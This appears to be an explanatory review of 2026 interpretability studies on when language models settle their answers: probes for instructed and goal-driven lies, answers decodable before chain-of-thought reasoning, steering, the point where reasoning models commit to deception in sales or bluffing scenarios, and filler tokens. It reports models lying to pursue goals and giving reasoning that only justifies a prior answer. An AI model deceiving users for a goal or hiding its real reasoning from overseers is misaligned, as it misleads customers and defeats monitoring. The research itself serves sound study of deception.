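An instruction to lie supplies the second factor in the formula directly. If the prompt only gives the model a goal, the model must arrive at a falsehood another way, and the internal pattern might differ. Yang and colleagues tested this with prompts that never mention lying. In one, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman told to do whatever he can to make the sale. When a customer asks whether the rigged emissions test was an accident, the model replies that it was. In another, the model plays an AI legal assistant that earns a high reward if the client picks an expensive service, although the prompt states that a cheaper one would suit the client better.

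The factuality direction also turned in these cases. The researchers then used their classifier again, which sorts runs into three groups by their path through the layers. For instructed lies, the groups are honest runs, successful lies and failed lies. For lies in pursuit of a goal, they are runs with an honest prompt, runs where the model answered falsely to pursue the goal, and runs where it answered truthfully despite the goal.

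| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on instructed lies | Accuracy on goal-driven lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Goal-driven lies | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Yang and colleagues compare the transfer results of 0.68 and 0.76 with the 0.33 expected from guessing. That baseline is low, because the honest prompt is worded differently from the others and may be easy to recognise. If the three groups were equally large, a classifier that always recognised the honest prompt but guessed between the other two groups would score 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2), or about 0.67. The classifier trained on instructed lies could therefore have reached 0.68 without detecting goal-driven lies at all. In the other direction, under the same assumptions, 0.76 would correspond to sorting successful from failed lies correctly 64 percent of the time, which is only modestly better than chance.

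Accuracy on those two groups alone would be more informative, since both come from prompts that push the model towards a falsehood. For the salesman, this would mean using the same sales prompt and comparing runs in which the model calls the emissions test an accident with runs in which it admits the deception.

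## How much of an answer can exist before the first written word

In most of the experiments so far, the answer was the first word of the reply, so the last prompt position had to favour it by the final layer. If a model writes its reasoning first, the answer may come hundreds of tokens later, and no trace of it has to exist when the reasoning starts. If the model already has an answer by then, the reasoning may only justify it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls an answer pre-committed if the model determines it before writing its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that leads up to the answer.

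### Yes or no at the colon

Cox and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 chat models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes/no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a soldier at Iwo Jima with an iPhone), whether a conclusion follows from a description of how three objects are ordered, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt contained four solved examples, then the question, then "Let's think step by step:".

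The researchers read the vector at that final colon. At each layer, they used 500 questions to calculate a probe direction, the mean vector of runs that end in "yes" minus the mean vector of runs that end in "no". They then scored each of 500 new questions by the cosine between its colon vector and this direction. The prompts listed the two answers as options A and B in random order, so the direction couldn't simply encode a letter.

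The reported AUC, also called AUROC, measures how well the scores separate the two answers. It is the probability that a random "yes" run scores higher than a random "no" run, not the share of correct predictions. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, the best cut-off classifies about 82 percent of runs correctly at an AUC of 0.9, and about 64 percent at 0.69.

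| Task | AUC across the five models | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning. It did much worse on logical deduction. The researchers appear to have picked the best layer by its score on the test questions, which slightly inflates all of these figures.

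The activations at the colon must contain the model's own verdict, including its mistakes. A probe that detected only whether a sentence really contains an anachronism could do fairly well, since the models usually answer correctly. But Qwen2.5 1.5B answered only 67 percent of the anachronism questions correctly, and its probe had an AUC of 0.988. If half of the sentences contain an anachronism, even a perfect detector of the truth would have an AUC between about 0.67 and 0.80, depending on how the model's errors split between "yes" and "no".

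The model may represent its verdict as a concept rather than a planned word. When the researchers applied the unembedding matrix to the probe directions, the top tokens tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms, and not the answer labels. They conclude that the probes detect judgments like "implausible", from which the answer follows.

### Taking the reasoning away

Cox and colleagues tested whether the models needed their reasoning, using 50 correct replies for each combination of model and task. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and let the model complete "So the best answer is:". In the other, they had GPT-5 edit the reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer.

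| Task | Answers that changed without reasoning | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Sports | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

Without the reasoning, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations. The exceptions were Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 1.5B on sports, where 52 and 32 percent changed, respectively.

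This shows that the models can usually reach the same answer without the reasoning. Cox and colleagues treat it as direct evidence that the models form their answers before the reasoning, which is a stronger claim. After the colon, the model still processes the ellipsis and the words "So the best answer is:", and could work out the answer there. On logical deduction, none of the 50 answers changed for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B, yet the probe at the colon had an AUC of only about 0.7. Either the activations at the colon encode the answer in a form that this probe can't detect, or the models worked it out at the later tokens.

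The second test shows that a pre-committed answer can still change. On anachronisms, the answer was almost perfectly readable at the colon, but misleading reasoning changed it in more than half of cases for every model. These answers were not yet formed in the strictest sense, which requires that nothing later can change them.

### Steering the model to the other answer

Cox and colleagues then tested whether the probe direction affects the answer. At the layer where the probe worked best, they added a multiple of the probe direction to the vector of every token after the colon. They varied the multiple in steps of 2, up to 20 toward "yes" or "no". As a baseline, they steered with random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe direction.

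Steering along the probe direction changed more answers than steering along random directions for every model and task. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, mainly because random directions had less effect on these larger models. Strong steering in a random direction often changed about half of the answers, as one would expect if it reduced the model to guessing. The conference abstract of the work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, gives a flip rate of over 50 percent for the probe direction, which would mean little without the random baseline.

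The experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the state at the colon does so in a normal run. The steering began after the colon and left the colon's state unchanged. It also continued through the answer tokens, so it may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no", as the researchers acknowledge. A more direct test would replace only the colon's vector with one from a question that leads to the opposite answer.

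Steering also changed the reasoning. In one example, a model had correctly answered that a sentence about Lionel Messi was implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In another, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected that same statement.

GPT-5-mini categorized the reasoning behind such wrong answers. The researchers gave it 200 of the cases twice to check its consistency, and the two classifications agreed 81.5 percent of the time. On the first pass, it classified 47 as having false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 as having true premises that didn't support it, and 108 as having both faults. The other 5 seemed sound. The false premises show that the direction can affect the argument as well as the final word. But more than half of the cases were incoherent,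 so the steering often damaged the model's reasoning.

Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The probe's AUC for this model exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there, steering changed barely more answers than the baseline did. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on what they write.

### Sums worked out in writing

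Arithmetic gives nearly the opposite result. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Every value was a single digit. The models also saw three solved examples of how to write out the steps, which for this problem means finding that B is 5 and then that A is 6.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each token, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, and tested each probe on 2,000 others. They did this for nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. Before the reasoning began, even the best probe recovered A in 18 to 26 percent of cases, and B in 29 to 67 percent. During the reasoning, accuracy rose to at least 93 percent for both variables. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures before the reasoning were 26 percent for A and 30 percent for B. For five of the nine models,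 the best probe's accuracy on A before the reasoning was exactly 17.8 percent, which may be what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit.

In Qwen2.5 7B, Kudo and colleagues also patched internal states from a run on one problem into a run on another. Patches in the written reasoning often changed the final answer, whereas patches in the original problem had little effect. Patches had the strongest effects at the equation the model was completing and at the last place where a needed value appeared.

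The patching is weaker evidence than the probes because the researchers kept the written steps fixed and let the model generate only the next digit. The model can work out that digit from the text "A = 2 + 4, A =", even if it had calculated the answer earlier. The experiment shows what the model relies on when the steps are available, but not whether it could have found the answer without them.

Even for "A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ?", which needs a single addition, the best probe in Qwen2.5 7B recovered A before the reasoning in only 36 percent of cases, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the probes' failure. A model of this size can presumably add 1 and 2 without writing anything down. It may not do so early because the solved examples start by copying an equation, which doesn't require the answer. The first sentence about Messi, by contrast, may depend on whether the model classifies the claim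 as plausible.

### Which answers are available early?

Kudo and colleagues discuss an earlier version of Cox's work and argue that its results are compatible with their own. A model can answer questions about sports or anachronisms from facts and common sense, without intermediate steps. For logical deduction, it must combine several statements, as it must in arithmetic, and the probe at the colon does poorly there too. Cox and colleagues give a similar explanation, that early answers are harder to decode on tasks where written reasoning helps more.

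This holds only roughly. Reasoning raised average accuracy by similar amounts on sports (9.4 percentage points) and logical deduction (9.7), but the average AUC was 0.91 on sports and 0.75 on logical deduction. Within logical deduction, the relationship is reversed for the two Gemma models. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC of the five models, 0.878, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, 0.688.

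The smaller model was right only 62 percent of the time, so it may often have been close to guessing. Cox and colleagues sampled every reply with some randomness, so chance could have decided many of its answers. A low AUC can therefore mean either that the model worked out the answer as it wrote or that it never had a firm answer. Running each question 20 times would help distinguish these cases. If the answer varies from run to run, no probe at the colon can predict it reliably.

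### A secret choice that no run contains

This limit follows from how the models work, and Shkolnikov (2026) demonstrates it with a guessing game in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The study showed two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly, and filled in the reply "DONE" for them. When the models later had to reveal their choices, their answers were spread across the ten options.

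The network's calculation is deterministic, and the text up to "DONE" is the same in every run, so the model's state at that point is the same whether the run will end in 3 or 7. The difference arises only when the software samples the answer, so the model had not already chosen 3 in one run and 7 in another.

The models could retrieve a choice that was in their context. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the model assigned that option a probability of about 99.9 percent. When a separate test asked for the value behind the option, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases. When Shkolnikov had the software sample a choice and added it to the transcript, the model's later preference matched that choice about 99 percent of the time.

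The model's state before the first word can still favour some options over others. If a model would answer 8 in 99 percent of runs, that state has, for practical purposes, already determined its answer. But a choice that differs between runs with the same text can't exist in advance. This argument stops applying once the model has written different reasoning in each run, because the tokens then differ.

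The same limit applies to the city names at the template tokens. Suppose that a model given the same prompt names Melbourne in 60 percent of runs and Sydney in the other 40 percent. The template tokens have identical states in every run, so they can't encode Melbourne as the answer in some runs and Sydney in others. They can contain only what all the runs share, such as a preference for large Australian cities other than Canberra. If the software always picks the most probable word, the prompt determines the lie, but the network may not rank that city first until the last layer.

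Given this limit, the probe's near-perfect AUC on anachronisms implies that few of those answers depended on which words the model happened to sample in its reasoning.

### When a reasoning model commits to deception

Running a model repeatedly from the same point can show how much of its answer is still undecided. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) use this method to study deception in four reasoning models. They built five situations in which a false or misleading statement would help the model, including a card game with bluffing, a used-car sale and a salary negotiation. The prompts never told the model to deceive.

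They divided each piece of reasoning into sentences. After a given sentence k, they kept the text so far, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception:

p(k) = (deceptive continuations after sentence k) / 50

The change caused by sentence k is p(k) - p(k-1). A rise of more than 0.3 counts as a commitment to deception. With 50 samples, the standard error is at most 0.07 for each rate and at most 0.10 for the difference between two rates, so the threshold is about three standard errors of the difference.

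| Model | Deceptive runs with a sudden commitment | Average position in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 58.2% | 66.5% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 40.6% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 26.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.0% | 57.3% |

When a sudden commitment occurred, it typically came more than halfway through the reasoning. In three of the four models, however, most deceptive runs had no such moment. In those runs, the probability of deception may have risen gradually or been high from the start.

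These figures don't measure how often a model has committed to deception before it starts to reason. Merrill and Srivastava kept only situations in which repeated runs had produced both honest and deceptive replies. This excludes cases where the prompt alone determines whether the model deceives, so the sample favours late commitments. Their definition of deception is also broad. In one situation, the model guides someone through a maze for a fee per instruction, and any move off a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model made a mistake.

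The missing figure is p(0), the rate of deception before the first sentence, measured over all situations, and it would be easy to obtain. If p(0) for a prompt is close to 0 or 1, the prompt nearly determines the outcome, and a probe at the last prompt position could in principle predict it. If p(0) is around 0.5, no probe there could do much better than guessing.

Merrill and Srivastava also patched attention heads at the sentence where the model commits. They selected 0.8 to 8.3 percent of all heads using the card game. Patching these heads made the deceptive sentence 46 to 75 percent less probable in that game and 31 to 77 percent less probable in the other situations. As with instructed lies, a small share of heads had a large effect, but these patches acted on sentences within the reasoning, long after the template tokens.

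### Do meaningless tokens help?

Written reasoning gives a model useful words to build on and more tokens at which to compute. Researchers can test the second benefit separately by inserting filler tokens between the question and the answer. These are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100. Like template tokens, they allow more parallel computation without lengthening the chain of steps. If they improve the answers, the model can benefit from extra tokens that carry no useful information.

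Early results with filler tokens, such as dots, were mostly negative, as Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) summarise in *Reading Between the Dots*. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. The forum post *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* describes the same outcome for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small models can learn to use filler tokens, but only after special training on problems whose steps can run in parallel. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Pfau and colleagues suspect that their model used the dots as placeholders for trying out different numbers.

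More capable models can benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition math problems, requiring it to answer immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45.2 percent without filler to 51.0 percent when the prompt counted to 300 after the problem. Dots, nonsense Latin, and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, the model solved 90.6 percent, so filler provided only about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did.

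Later studies found larger gains on some tasks, but no gain or even a loss on others:

| Study | Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Kimi K2 | systems of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | adding two recalled numbers | 21.1% | 24.1% |
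| Baherwani and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | nested arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Baherwani and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | four-digit multiplication | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Greenblatt | DeepSeek V3 | nested arithmetic | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| Greenblatt | Gemini 3 Pro | nested arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% |

The second study, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), covers 13 models. The largest gain from filler was 30 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers couldn't insert the filler into that model's reply themselves.

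DeepSeek V3 nearly doubled its accuracy on systems of equations but showed no clear gain on nested arithmetic, so the benefit depends on the task as well as the model. Some losses in accuracy may have nothing to do with computation. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 397B lists of animals or colours as filler, its multiplication accuracy fell from about 91 percent to almost zero because it stopped answering in the required format.

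### Computation or copies?

A filler token could contain the answer without having helped compute it, because attention might have copied the value from an earlier token. Similarly, a rhyme can be readable at a line break even if the model doesn't use the information there. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites work that uses extra tokens both to hold a summary of earlier context and to allow more computation.

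Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their problems begins "ab = 51; da = 2ab - 21" and ends by asking for 3da - 79. For these steps, a model has to double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, and compute 3 × 81 - 79 = 164. The value 81 appears nowhere in the prompt. In 82 percent of the problems that DeepSeek V3 solved, the logit lens showed the corresponding value among the top two numbers at the filler tokens, so these tokens hold more than copies of the prompt.

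That still leaves open where the model calculated the value. It could have done so at the end of the question, with attention then copying the result to the filler. The readings without filler make this less likely, because there the intermediate values appeared one after another through the layers at the last position, where the answer begins. With 25 dots, they appeared at the dots, in the same order of layers. The model seems to use the dots for part of a calculation that it would otherwise do at the last position.

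When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number was readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

To test whether the model uses these values, the researchers copied the filler tokens' stored keys and values from one run into a second. For problems with one recalled fact, this raised the first run's answer from 96th to 11th place in the second run's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. For the equations, the first run's answer rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it in 6 percent of cases.

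The most precise version used pairs of problems that differed in only one of two recalled numbers. Transplanting all the filler tokens raised the other run's answer by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable raised it by 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12. In this case, the logit lens had correctly identified the tokens that mattered. Still, the model rarely switched completely to the other run's answer, which suggests it also gets information from elsewhere, most obviously the question itself.

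However, filler can help even if it contains no information about the question. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3 235B multiplication problems without solved examples and blocked the filler's attention to everything before it. Some types of filler still improved the answers, even though the filler tokens had no access to the problem and so could not be used to calculate anything about it or copy anything from it. The researchers suggest that the extra tokens may have changed how attention was distributed or shifted the position of the answer. A rise in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that filler tokens are used for computation. The evidence for computation is much stronger in DeepSeek V3, where accuracy rises, intermediate values are readable and transplants succeed.

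These results make it plausible that chat models also do useful computation at template tokens, which have as little meaning as filler tokens. They are weaker evidence about Llama 3.1 8B, which has only five template tokens, while most of these tests used dozens or hundreds of filler tokens. It is also far smaller than the open models that benefited from filler, such as DeepSeek V3 with 671 billion parameters. The template-token ablations remain more direct evidence about Llama 3.1 8B.

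### Newer models need fewer written steps

As models improve, they can immediately answer some questions that weaker models may have to work out in writing. Baherwani and colleagues tested models on nested arithmetic with five to seven operations, without reasoning or filler. Llama 4 Maverick solved 13.6 percent of the problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.8 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 99.8 percent.

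The probes that found no early answer to "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" were run on models released in 2024 with at most 34 billion parameters. The same probes might find the answer in a current frontier model before it writes the first step.
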